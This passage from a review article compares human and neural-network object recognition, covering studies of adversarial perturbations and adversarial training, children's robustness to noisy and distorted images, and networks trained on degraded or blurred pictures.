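The researchers chose the wrong labels either at random or by a fixed rule that gave every picture from one category the same wrong label. They also repeated the experiment on a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader categories:

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on reduced ImageNet |
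|---|---|---|
| Original photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, wrong labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The most surprising result is in the last row, where the new network got 43.7% of the test right, compared with 10% for guessing. A person who learned from those pictures would conclude that the word for a dog is "cat" and get nearly everything wrong. The network must have learned something about real cats from the perturbations, since nothing else in the pictures matched their labels.

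If this is correct, adversarial perturbations exploit real regularities in photographs that people don't notice or don't use. It would also explain why perturbations transfer, since networks trained on similar photographs would learn similar regularities. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the relabelled pictures, and those that learned the most were also fooled most often by the original network's perturbations.

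### Bugs as well as features

Some of the accuracy in the experiment may come from features that people also use. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, points out that a perturbation towards "cat" may add faint traces of these features. He calculates that these traces can account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points in the random-label version. They are a less likely explanation for the fixed-rule version, in which the clearly visible features all point to the wrong answer.

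Nakkiran (2019) raised the main objection in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He computed perturbations that fooled one network but did not affect ten others trained on the same task. They fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but another newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for perturbations made by the usual method. He then repeated the fixed-rule experiment. A network trained on images with the usual perturbations classified 23.7% of the real test photographs correctly, but one trained on images with his perturbations managed only 2.5%. It had learned to associate what was visible in the images with the wrong labels, as a person would. His perturbations evidently contained no useful information about the categories, so they exploited faults in one network.

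Nakkiran also showed how such faults can arise. He trained a network to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, but mislabelled 10% of the training images. The task has no subtle patterns to exploit, and a simple classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9. After long training, however, changes of 0.01 fooled the network on almost every image, because it had fitted the wrong labels. When he stopped the training early, the network was robust.

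Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial perturbations exploit useful features. They argued that fixing the faults would not remove the vulnerability as long as networks also rely on fragile features. Nakkiran's results are compatible with that narrower claim and support it in one respect, since the perturbations from which a new network learned nothing were also the ones that didn't transfer.

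The share of each kind seems to depend on the size of the change. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, trained four more copies of a ResNet-50 from different random starting weights. They counted a perturbation as a bug if it fooled the original but had almost no effect on the copies. By the loosest of their three cut-offs, bugs made up 39.6% of successful perturbations when each pixel could change by up to 3 levels out of 255, but only 0.2% when it could change by up to 8. Bugs were also much easier to undo. Small random crops, rotations and colour changes restored the correct label for 85.7% of images with perturbations made in Nakkiran's way, but for only 4.5% of images with ordinary ones.

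This measure assumes that all the copies learn the same features, so it would count a useful feature as a bug if only the original had learned it. Even so, it makes the dispute look less like a choice between two theories. At the sizes researchers usually test, most perturbations appear to exploit patterns that different networks share. Finding out whether people are also sensitive to any of these patterns requires human experiments.

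### Brief glimpses

Experimenters have to make perturbations for networks and test whether they also fool people, because they cannot read the weights of a brain to compute a perturbation for a person directly. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) made perturbations for ten CNNs at once, because a perturbation that fools many networks is more likely to fool another observer. They also put a layer in front of each CNN that blurred the image away from the centre of gaze, as the eye does.

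Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about 65 milliseconds, followed by a series of noise masks, and chose between two categories, so guessing would score 50%. The pairs were cat or dog, spider or snake, and broccoli or cabbage. The perturbations changed pixels by up to 32 levels out of 255, which is large enough to see. In a control condition, the researchers turned each perturbation upside down before adding it, to check whether any pattern of that strength would do the same harm. They report how many people did worse with the real perturbation:

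| Categories | People tested | Worse than with clean pictures | Worse than with upside-down perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spider or snake | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

The difference from the control was statistically clear for pets and vegetables and borderline for spiders and snakes. But it doesn't prove that the perturbations made a cat look like a dog, because they may have worked by damaging the picture's edges. A perturbation computed for a picture follows its edges and can blur or break them, while the upside-down perturbation used as a control no longer lines up with them.

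Another condition tested whether the perturbation does more than damage the picture. People saw, for example, an airplane whose pixel values had been shifted by up to 40 levels towards "dog", and had to answer "cat" or "dog". Neither answer was correct, so damage to the picture could not favour one over the other. In all three groups of categories, people chose the category that the perturbation targeted significantly more than half the time. The bias was reliable only when they answered quickly.

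With unlimited time, people generally still saw the original object. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that recurrent processing may protect people, and that adding something similar to networks might make them more robust. The experiment doesn't establish this, because a longer look also provides more evidence about the real object, regardless of how the brain processes it. For the same reason, masking doesn't settle how people recognise partly hidden objects.

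### Guessing the machine's answer

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019), people could look for longer but had a different task. Five of the eight experiments used "fooling images", abstract patterns that another program had produced to make a network confidently classify them as familiar objects. A typical example is a golden blob that AlexNet classified as a bagel. These images were not made by altering a photograph, so there is no perturbation to measure.

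Two hundred people saw 48 of these images and were asked to guess which of two labels the machine had given. One was the machine's label and the other came from a different image in the set. They picked the machine's label 74% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Further experiments made the choice harder:

- With the machine's second choice as the alternative (for example, "pretzel" instead of "bagel"), most people preferred the machine's first choice for 71% of the images.
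- With all 48 labels to choose from, where guessing would score about 2%, the machine's label was among the five most popular human answers for 63% of the images.
- With eight images that looked like television static, people had to pick the one that matched a label such as "robin". They did better than the 12.5% expected from guessing on all eight.

The other three experiments did use perturbations. One showed people handwritten digits with up to 14% of the pixels changed and asked which of the nine wrong digits the machine had mistaken each one for. They did better than chance on 73% of the images. Another used photographs altered only in a small patch in one corner, and the third used computer-drawn 3-D objects that the machine misnamed from several angles. In both, people again tended to prefer the machine's label to a random one. This may have been fairly easy with the photographs, because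 the altered patch sometimes looked like a tiny version of the object named in the machine's label.

Because people can guess a machine's mistake without making it themselves, Zhou and Firestone asked another group what each fooling image was, using the same 48 labels. Of these people, 90% agreed with the machine more often than chance. This fits Firestone's distinction between performance and competence, since people who would normally say "a blob" gave the machine's answer when they had to choose a label. However, many of the results are shares of people or images above chance, so a person who is barely above chance counts as much as one who is nearly always right.

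*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, by Marin Dujmović and colleagues (2020), reanalysed the agreement and ran five further experiments. The agreement was weak and varied greatly between people and between images. Much of what remained looked like educated guessing from superficial features, such as choosing "bagel" over "pinwheel" because the image was golden. When the alternatives also matched such features, people seldom chose the machine's label. Agreement fell to near chance once the researchers controlled for the choice of images, the alternatives and the method of making the images. They also found it easy to make images that fooled ImageNet networks but meant nothing to people.

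Funke and colleagues cite this work as an example of how the choice of images and labels can create or remove a similarity between people and machines. The two studies agree more than their titles suggest. Some fooling images share a colour or texture with the object the network reports, and people can use this when they have to. This overlap is only weak evidence that people and networks recognise objects in the same way, because the networks treated these features as sufficient and people didn't.

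### Longer looks and better perturbations

Adversarial perturbations can influence people even when they have a long time to look and aren't asked to guess a machine's answer. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two altered versions of the same photograph, such as a vase of flowers, and asked which looked more like a cat. The researchers had altered one version towards "cat" and the other towards something else. People chose the "cat" version slightly but reliably more often than the 50% expected from guessing, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 levels out of 255.

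The change is much smaller than in the 2018 experiment, but the test is also much more sensitive. A faint preference, repeated over many people and pictures, was enough to produce the result, without anyone having to mistake the flowers for a cat. The result suggests that people can faintly detect the patterns networks use but give them very little weight. Veerabadran and colleagues attribute the effect to statistical regularities in natural images that both people and networks are sensitive to, rather than to the details of a network's design.

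Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo found a far larger effect in *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* (2023). People assigned each picture to one of nine animal categories, so random guessing would be right 11% of the time. Perturbations made for ordinary networks hardly changed people's answers. Those made for networks trained to resist attacks, with the same limit on size, strongly disrupted the answers and could also steer people towards a chosen category. The effect on people approached the effect on the robust networks.

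The researchers limited the overall size of a perturbation, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes, to 30. Over 150,528 inputs, that is a typical change of about 20 levels out of 255, ten times the limit in the smallest condition of Veerabadran's experiment. An overall size of 30 is still less than a quarter of the usual difference between two unrelated photographs, which is about 130. At that size, a perturbation can add a faint beak or a different pair of ears. If most people then report a bird, it is debatable whether they are mistaken or the picture now partly shows a bird.

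Small changes can therefore alter what people see, but people are much less sensitive than ordinary networks to the perturbations that fool those networks. Part of this difference arises because the perturbations are computed for the network being tested, not for people. Nakkiran's figures allow a rough correction for this. With changes of up to 8 levels, 52.1% of the usual perturbations also led a newly trained network of the same design to the chosen wrong label. No experiment has found anything close to that in people with time to look, although a network with the same design and training data is much more similar to the target network than a person is.

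### Training on attacked images

Gaziv's robust networks were products of adversarial training, the most widely used defence. Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss $L$ small, where the loss measures how wrong the network's answer is. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small even after the worst change within a set limit:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\,\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

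In adversarial training, the computer takes a batch of training images, searches for a perturbation of each one that increases the model's error, and adjusts the weights so that the model labels the altered images correctly. Because this changes the weights, it has to search again for the next batch. On Ilyas and colleagues' account, fragile features then stop helping the model, since the attacker can always reverse them.

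Goodfellow and colleagues used an early version of adversarial training to reduce their digit network's error on attacked images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size barely helped, with errors of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. This fits the linear example, where random changes hardly move the score and so give the network nothing to learn from. Training on pictures repainted in other styles helps with noise and bad weather, but Funke and colleagues doubt that it would help against adversarial perturbations.

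In a more recent comparison using Crawford and colleagues' networks for CIFAR-10, an ordinary ResNet-50 got 0.7% of the images right with changes of up to 8 levels out of 255, while an adversarially trained one got 61.6%. The adversarially trained network's accuracy fell to 14.2% at 16 levels and 1.4% at 32. Adversarial training had roughly quadrupled the size of change needed to disturb the features that the network used, from about 3 levels to about 13.

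Adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training. If the search for each perturbation takes ten steps, each with a forward and backward pass through the network, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation. It also usually lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs. When Aleksander Madry and colleagues made this form of training standard in 2017, their larger network's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 photographs fell from 95.2% to 87.3%. A loss is to be expected if fragile features help to predict the label, because the network has to do without them.

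The loss of accuracy may be avoidable. Ilyas and colleagues describe a simple task for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but only adversarial training finds it. Ordinary training finds one that is accurate but fragile. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training slightly improved accuracy on clean digits. For photographs, much larger training sets have since narrowed the gap but not closed it.

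### When the attacked image changes category

The standard test of defences comes from RobustBench, a public ranking that uses CIFAR-10 photographs with changes of up to 8 levels. It runs AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks meant to prevent researchers from reporting success against a weak attack. Ordinary networks score close to 100% on the clean photographs and close to zero under attack. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74% under attack, a record at the time and 3 points above the previous one.

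The researchers also showed people some of the attacked images that had fooled their best network, and estimated from the answers that people would correctly identify about 90% of the whole attacked set. The network failed on roughly 26 of every 100 images. If people would get nearly all of the other 74 right, they could name about 16 of the 26 that the network got wrong.

People therefore led by about 16 points but still fell 10 points short of a perfect score. Bartoldson and colleagues attribute this shortfall to images that no longer show their original category. A CIFAR-10 photograph has only 1,024 pixels, so a small change may make a blurry cat look plausibly like a dog. Under the benchmark's rules, a change of 8 levels never alters the correct answer, so an observer who reports the dog is counted as wrong.

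Human accuracy is only an estimate from a small experiment, and it doesn't measure how well people would withstand an attack designed for them, but it is a more sensible target than 100%. To score 100%, a network would have to call some pictures cats after they had come to look like dogs, presumably by relying on traces of the original that people can't see. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to the results of networks of different sizes trained on different amounts of data, and these predicted that robust accuracy would also level off at about 90%. They judged that getting close to that limit just by making networks and training sets larger would be impractical.

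## Children, and networks trained on degraded images

People may recognise noisy and blurred pictures well because they have seen many poor images, for example in fog, at dusk or from the corner of the eye. Or the human visual system may learn from clear views in a way that also works for poor ones. Studies of children can help separate these explanations because children have had less time to practise, and studies of networks can help because researchers control the training images.

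### Children on the 16-category task

*The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann, 2023) compared 146 children aged 4 to 15 with nine adults and five networks. The researchers adapted the 16-category task for the children, who saw each picture for 300 milliseconds instead of 200 and then pointed to an icon on a laminated sheet, with no time limit. Children chose to be a spy, detective, scientist or safari guide in training, collected coins and stars, and could stop after any block of 20 pictures. The study collected 23,474 trials.

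Each person did one of three experiments. The first used salt-and-pepper noise, which turns a share of the pixels black or white. The second used eidolon distortion, which shifts the picture's contours and patterns about locally, rather like rippled glass. The third used cue-conflict images. These are the accuracies with salt-and-pepper noise, where guessing would score 6.25%:

| Observer | No noise | 10% of pixels | 20% of pixels | 35% of pixels |
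|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 4–6 | 70.6% | 56.1% | 58.1% | 30.6% |
| Ages 7–9 | 90.7% | 70.7% | 66.1% | 45.4% |
| Ages 10–12 | 93.0% | 72.3% | 66.4% | 45.7% |
| Ages 13–15 | 94.4% | 78.4% | 73.4% | 50.9% |
| Adults | 95.8% | 83.8% | 71.7% | 52.9% |
| VGG-19 (1.3 million training images) | 97.5% | 15.0% | 6.3% | 7.5% |
| ResNeXt (1.3 million) | 98.8% | 70.0% | 28.8% | 7.5% |
| BiT-M (14 million) | 98.8% | 90.0% | 78.8% | 58.8% |
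| SWSL (940 million) | 100% | 90.0% | 71.3% | 47.5% |
| SWAG (3.6 billion) | 100% | 97.5% | 96.3% | 76.3% |

The youngest children did worse than every network on clean pictures but far better than the two ImageNet-trained networks under heavy noise. SWAG beat the adults at every noise level. But with the strongest eidolon distortion, adults scored 54.6%, the youngest children 29.3% and SWAG 22.5%. ResNeXt did best among the networks, at 26.3%, although SWAG had trained on nearly 3,000 times as many images.

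Huber and colleagues conclude that robustness is essentially in place by the age of five. They base this on the share of clean-image accuracy that each group keeps, because young children are less accurate even on clean images. With 20% noise, the youngest group kept 82% and adults kept 75%. With 35% noise, the figures were 43% and 55%, and with the strongest eidolon distortion they were 38% and 55%. The conclusion is therefore fair for moderate noise but overstates young children's robustness to heavy distortion. The adult scores come from only three people per experiment. The published confidence intervals are about half as wide as those calculated with the study's own formula, but the children's lead over ResNeXt under heavy noise is large enough to remain clear with the corrected intervals.

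Much of the youngest group's weakness came from particular categories. They recognised only 36% of the clean pictures of clocks, compared with 97% for adults, but were nearly as good as adults with airplanes. Huber and colleagues infer that children mainly add new categories as they grow up and don't change how they recognise objects.

Two other results support this. The youngest children had a shape bias of 88%, not far below the adults' 97%, while no network exceeded 57%. Children and adults also tended to fail on the same noisy pictures. On distorted images, the average error consistency between people of different ages was 0.36, compared with 0.13 between people and networks.

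### Counting the images a child has seen

To compare children's experience with the networks' training, Huber and colleagues estimated how many images a person has seen. They treated each fixation, the short pause between two eye movements, as a possible image. The estimate is then

$$N = \frac{T \times f}{k}$$

where $T$ is the number of seconds a person has been awake since birth, $f$ is the number of fixations per second and $k$ is the number of fixations that count as one new image. A five-year-old has been awake for about 99 million seconds and makes 2.56 fixations per second, which comes to about 254 million fixations. Successive fixations often land on the same scene, so the researchers also tried values of 3, 24 and 60 for $k$. These give 85 million, 10.6 million and 4.2 million images.

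The lowest estimate is described as one new image per minute, but it counts one image per 60 fixations, which a five-year-old makes in about 23 seconds. One image per minute would give 1.7 million images, close to the size of ImageNet.

Networks can be counted in two ways as well, because they usually see each training image many times. The next table gives both counts, with accuracy averaged over the two stronger levels of noise and of eidolon distortion:

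| Observer | Accuracy on distorted images | Images seen |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 4–6 | 43% | 4 to 254 million |
| Ages 7–9 | 56% | 7 to 405 million |
| Ages 13–15 | 64% | 13 to 779 million |
| ResNeXt | 28% | 1.3 million, shown 115 million times in total |
| BiT-M | 51% | 14 million, shown 420 million times in total |
| SWAG | 66% | 3.6 billion, shown 7.2 billion times in total |

SWAG was about as robust as the teenagers but had seen at least nine times as many images, even if each of the teenagers' fixations counts as a new image. The comparison with BiT-M gives weaker support to the claim that people need less data. BiT-M was trained on 14 million different images, about as many as a seven-year-old would have seen at one new image every eight seconds or so, and it was about as accurate as a seven-year-old. People clearly need less data than BiT-M only if repeated showings of an image count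 towards the network's total and near-repeats don't count towards the child's.

Dividing by $k$ may underestimate how much a child learns from near-repeats. *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning* (2026) describes a theory in which toddlers learn because an object's identity changes slowly while its image changes fast. On this theory, a hundred fixations on a turning cup show which views belong to the same object, which a hundred unrelated photographs can't do. Toddlers also choose what they see. *Visual Sensitivities in Toddlers' Hands Provide a Foundation for Shape Perception* (2026) reports that they hold objects to see a narrow selection of the possible views, with the object's long axis in certain positions. Huber and colleagues suggest that children may also create extra training images when they imagine or dream.

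A more basic problem with using the estimate to explain robustness is that it counts all images, and most of what a child sees is clear. A five-year-old may have seen millions of dim or out-of-focus images but hardly any with salt-and-pepper noise. The estimate is therefore relevant to how much visual experience people need in total, but is of little help in working out how much of it has to be degraded.

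### Brief looks at broken outlines

Vladislav Ayzenberg and colleagues tested even younger children in *Fast and robust visual object recognition in young children* (2025). Three-year-olds could identify objects in sparse, disrupted pictures shown for only 100 milliseconds, with masks before and after. Models matched the children only if trained on more examples of objects than a child could experience.

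*Fast and robust visual recognition young children* (Ayzenberg and Lourenco, 2024), an earlier version of the work, reports tests of 128 children aged three to five. The children saw outlines that were complete, distorted or missing pieces, and chose between two answers. Four- and five-year-olds did better than chance with all three kinds of outline at every viewing time. Three-year-olds did so with complete outlines, but at only one viewing time for each of the other two kinds. With two answers, a score only slightly above 50% could be better than chance, so these results show that young children can do the task but not that they do it as well as adults.

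The models rarely matched the four- and five-year-olds, even though they had help that the children did not. For each pair of objects, such as an airplane and a car, the researchers fitted six types of classifier to the model's activity for up to 300 photographs and used the best result. Recurrent models generally did better than feedforward ones, and training on images repainted in various styles also improved results.

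Temple University (2025) announced that the children had outperformed the best vision models available, but also acknowledged that models with more visual experience than a person can have did better than the children. That exception probably covers the kind of model most people now use. Whether it covers a given model depends on how one counts the images a child has seen, and Huber and colleagues' estimates alone differ by a factor of 60.

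Some kinds of robustness develop later. In *Perceptual reorganization from prior knowledge emerges late in childhood*, four- and five-year-olds looked for parts of objects in two-tone images, with a cue to what each image showed. They often found parts that had a clear outline. When the outline was unclear, they tended to pick a nearby shape with a plausible outline, such as one that looked like a hat but was in the wrong place.

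### Training on one distortion, testing on another

If experience with degraded images explains human robustness, it must also help with distortions people have never seen. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues found little such transfer in networks. Networks trained on a single distortion beat people on that distortion, but a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise was close to chance on uniform noise, and vice versa, even though the two look much alike to people.

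Training on a wider variety of images did not solve the problem. The researchers trained two more networks on eight kinds of image each, with each network leaving out one of the two noises. Both did well on the kinds they had trained on but scored only 11 to 14% on the noise they had missed, compared with more than 70% for a network trained on that noise. However, training on photographs repainted in the styles of paintings had improved accuracy on most of the ImageNet-C corruptions, so some altered training images can help networks recognise other kinds of distorted image.

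Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021), in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, had more success. They used two kinds of noise. Gaussian noise changes each pixel independently, while phase-scrambled noise has cloud-like patches of light and dark. They measured the amount of signal that 20 people and eight standard networks needed to name half the objects, on a scale from 0 (only noise) to 1 (no noise):

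| Observer | Gaussian noise | Phase-scrambled noise |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.255 | 0.315 |
| Standard networks | 0.535 | 0.446 |

People needed less signal than the networks and found cloudy noise harder than Gaussian noise, while the networks had more trouble with Gaussian noise. Averaging neighbouring pixels removes much of the Gaussian noise but little of the cloudy kind, so people may be averaging in a similar way, which the networks evidently weren't.

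The researchers then trained VGG-19 further with both kinds of noise. They had to include clean pictures as well, because a network trained only on heavy noise got worse at recognising clean ones. After this training, VGG-19 needed less signal than any of the 20 people and, like them, did worse with the cloudy noise.

Training on one of these noises did not help with the other, but some of the benefit carried over to different distortions. Networks trained on Gaussian noise, for example, became much better at recognising images with salt-and-pepper noise. This seems to contradict Geirhos and colleagues, but Jang and colleagues began with a network that could already recognise clean photographs, and they used Gaussian instead of uniform noise. Neither study tested which difference matters. In 2020, Evgenia Rusak and colleagues in Tübingen also reported that carefully tuned training with Gaussian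 noise improved accuracy on many ImageNet-C corruptions that the networks had not been trained on.

Jang and colleagues also collected 102 photographs of vehicles in rain, snow or fog. A network trained on both artificial noises recognised more of these vehicles than a standard network did. The two networks recognised about the same number of vehicles in clear weather.

The most recent comparison is a conference abstract, Parde, Zhao and Tong (2026), in *Better Models Through Worse Images*. They trained AlexNet and VGG-19 on blur, two types of noise, or simulated snow, fog and rain. Together with the two earlier studies, their results give this picture of what transfers:

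| Training images | Untrained images that improved | Little or no improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Salt-and-pepper or uniform noise (Geirhos and colleagues) | A few other distortions, slightly | The other of the two noises |
| Gaussian noise (Jang and colleagues) | Salt-and-pepper noise | Phase-scrambled noise |
| Phase-scrambled noise (Jang and colleagues) | Images with only fine detail left | Gaussian noise; blurred images got worse |
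| Blur (Parde and colleagues) | Noise | |
| Gaussian or uniform noise (Parde and colleagues) | Blur, modestly | |
| Snow, fog and rain (Parde and colleagues) | Noise and blur, weakly | |

Blur training gave the broadest gains, probably because it forces a network to use coarse patterns, which pixel noise damages least. Parde and colleagues attribute the poor results of weather training to its mildness, since networks trained on mild noise did about as badly. The abstract gives no accuracies, so the size of these differences is unknown. The two networks are also old, and blur training may not help a web-scale model as much, because its training data already includes many blurred photographs.

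### Whether trained networks resemble people

Jang and colleagues also tested whether the same noisy pictures are hard for trained networks and for people. They had 20 people watch 800 pictures emerge gradually from Gaussian noise and stop each one when they could name the object. The amount of signal the noise-trained VGG-19 needed for each picture correlated at 0.53 with the amount people needed, compared with 0.24 for a standard VGG-19. When the people were split into two groups, the groups' averages correlated at 0.94, so the noise-trained network still missed much of what makes a picture hard for people.

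People also marked the parts of each picture they had relied on. Both networks used similar parts when there was little noise, but only the noise-trained network did when there was a lot of noise.

The researchers then scanned the brains of eight people as they looked at 16 pictures, each shown clean and in both kinds of noise. For every visual area and every layer of the networks, they calculated how similar the responses to each pair of pictures were. From the fourth layer on, the pattern of similarities in the noise-trained network matched the brain's more closely than the standard network's did. The standard network had received the same amount of extra training on clean pictures, so extra training alone doesn't explain the difference.

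Parde and colleagues found that training on blur and on weather effects also brought networks closer to the human pattern of easy and hard pictures, though training on noise had the largest effect. All these experiments compare a network that has seen degraded images with one that has seen almost none. People have certainly seen some, so we would expect the first network to be the better model of them. The results are good evidence that standard training sets are too clean, but weaker evidence that people became robust in the same way as the trained networks.

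### Adults who practise on noisy pictures

Jang and Tong (2025), in *Category-specific perceptual learning of robust object recognition modelled using deep neural networks*, tested whether adults can still improve at recognising objects in noise. Twenty people practised over four sessions on 800 pictures that emerged gradually from noise. Afterwards they needed less signal to recognise objects in new pictures, so they had not just memorised the practice pictures.

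Next, the researchers trained 16 people to recognise animals in noisy images and 16 others to recognise vehicles, furniture and other objects in noisy images. Each group improved only with what it had practised, which suggests that practice does not teach people a general ability to filter out noise. All 16 people in the animal group got better at recognising animals, but the group showed no gain with objects. In the object group, 13 of 16 improved with objects, and the group showed no gain with animals. The difference between practised and unpractised categories was very clear for the animal group but only marginal for the object group (p = 0.099), so the object group's result needs repeating.

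By contrast, standard networks trained on noisy images of animals improved a lot with animals and moderately with objects. But networks first trained on all the categories in moderate noise, until they were about as good as people, then improved only with the categories they practised. In VGG-19, the general gains appeared in the early layers and the category-specific ones in the late layers.

Jang and Tong suggest that adults resemble the second kind of network because everyday life has already given them the general part. The results fit that explanation, but they would also fit if people were born with the general part, since practice would still have only specific gains left to add. The experiment shows that people can learn to see better in noise, at least for particular categories, but not where the considerable robustness they already had came from.

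### Blurred vision in infancy

Newborns see very little fine detail. Their vision sharpens quickly over the first months and keeps improving for several years. In 2018, Lukas Vogelsang, Pawan Sinha and colleagues proposed that the early blur is useful. An infant who can't see fine detail has to learn from large patterns, such as how the eyes and mouth are arranged. The infant may then keep combining information over large areas once detail becomes visible.

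The idea came from people born with dense cataracts, which block nearly all patterned vision. By the time surgeons remove them, the eye has matured, so the patient misses the blurriest stage. In 2001, Richard Le Grand, Daphne Maurer and colleagues reported on people treated at roughly two to six months of age. Years later, they could tell apart faces with different eyes or mouths as well as other people could, but they had trouble when only the spacing between the features differed.

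The older explanation is that the brain needs visual input during a critical period in early life. We can't tell from these patients which explanation is right, because each of them missed both the blur and the early input. Another limitation is that the evidence is about faces, which people seem to recognise more as wholes than they do other objects.

Researchers can partly separate the two explanations by using networks, because they can remove the blur without removing the early training. Vogelsang and colleagues trained a CNN on blurred and sharp faces in different orders. When the blurred faces came first, the network developed filters that covered larger areas, and it recognised faces over a wider range of blur.

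In another study from 2021, Jang and Tong found that training a network on blurred and then clear images kept it robust to blur when the images were of faces, but not when they were of objects. As the object images became clearer, the network came to rely on fine detail. They concluded that blurred vision in infancy is not enough to explain how well adults recognise blurred objects. It may matter that people see blur throughout life, everywhere away from the centre of gaze. A network that moves on to clear photographs no longer needs features that survive blur.

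Colour provides a similar case that does involve objects. In 2024, Sinha's group reported on ten children who had been blind from birth and gained sight years later. They were much worse at recognising objects in pictures when the colour was removed, whereas other children of the same age did equally well without it. The group suggests that newborns learn to manage without colour because they see it poorly, while these children had fairly mature colour vision from their first day of sight. Years of blindness could also have affected them in other ways.

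Zejin Lu, Tim Kietzmann and colleagues (2025) combined several of these changes in one training sequence, in which sharpness, sensitivity to contrast and colour all improved as they do in a growing child. They reported that the resulting networks relied far more on shape than usual and coped better with corrupted images and adversarial perturbations. This is the best support so far for a developmental sequence in object recognition. But the sequence changes three things at once, so the result doesn't show that blur in particular helps. The network also sees many degraded images, which can help in any order, so showing that the order matters requires a comparison with training on the same images shuffled.

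Infant vision is slow as well as blurred. *Slow vision as a developmental feature* reports that infants took about seven times as long as adults to categorise objects at four months, and three times as long at nine months. According to Indiana University's *Learning from infant perspective*, video from cameras on infants' heads changes slowly at first and faster as they grow, and training networks on it in that order improved later recognition.

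### Where human robustness might come from

Tong's group thinks that people acquire robustness from rain, snow, dust and other everyday conditions. The group's 2026 result makes this harder to believe, because training on simulated bad weather helped networks much less than training on strong artificial noise, which children hardly ever see. But strong degradation has other natural sources. In near darkness, so little light reaches each receptor in the eye that the image becomes noisy, and infants' vision is severely blurred.

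Alternatively, the visual system may need few degraded images because of how it develops or learns. Some of its organisation appears early. O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*, report categories in the brain activity of two-month-olds. Henry, in *Babies can categorise objects from as young as two months old*, describes scans of 130 infants, from which researchers could predict which of 12 categories an infant was looking at. But two-month-olds have already had several hundred waking hours in which to learn, and being able to distinguish categories doesn't mean they can recognise them through noise.

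Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, attribute networks' unhumanlike strategies mostly to their training images and tasks, and less to their architecture. They acknowledge that training on first-person video had brought little benefit by then, perhaps because the video datasets were too small.

Larger collections of such video would allow a direct test. Researchers could train one network on everything a child's camera recorded and another on the same recordings without the dark, blurred and obscured parts. If the second network were much less robust than the first, everyday degradation would be a good explanation for human robustness. If it were almost as robust, the explanation would more likely be the order of the views or how the network learns from them. A head camera records a sharp image even where the infant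 sees a blurred one, so the researchers would have to add that blur to the first network's training images.
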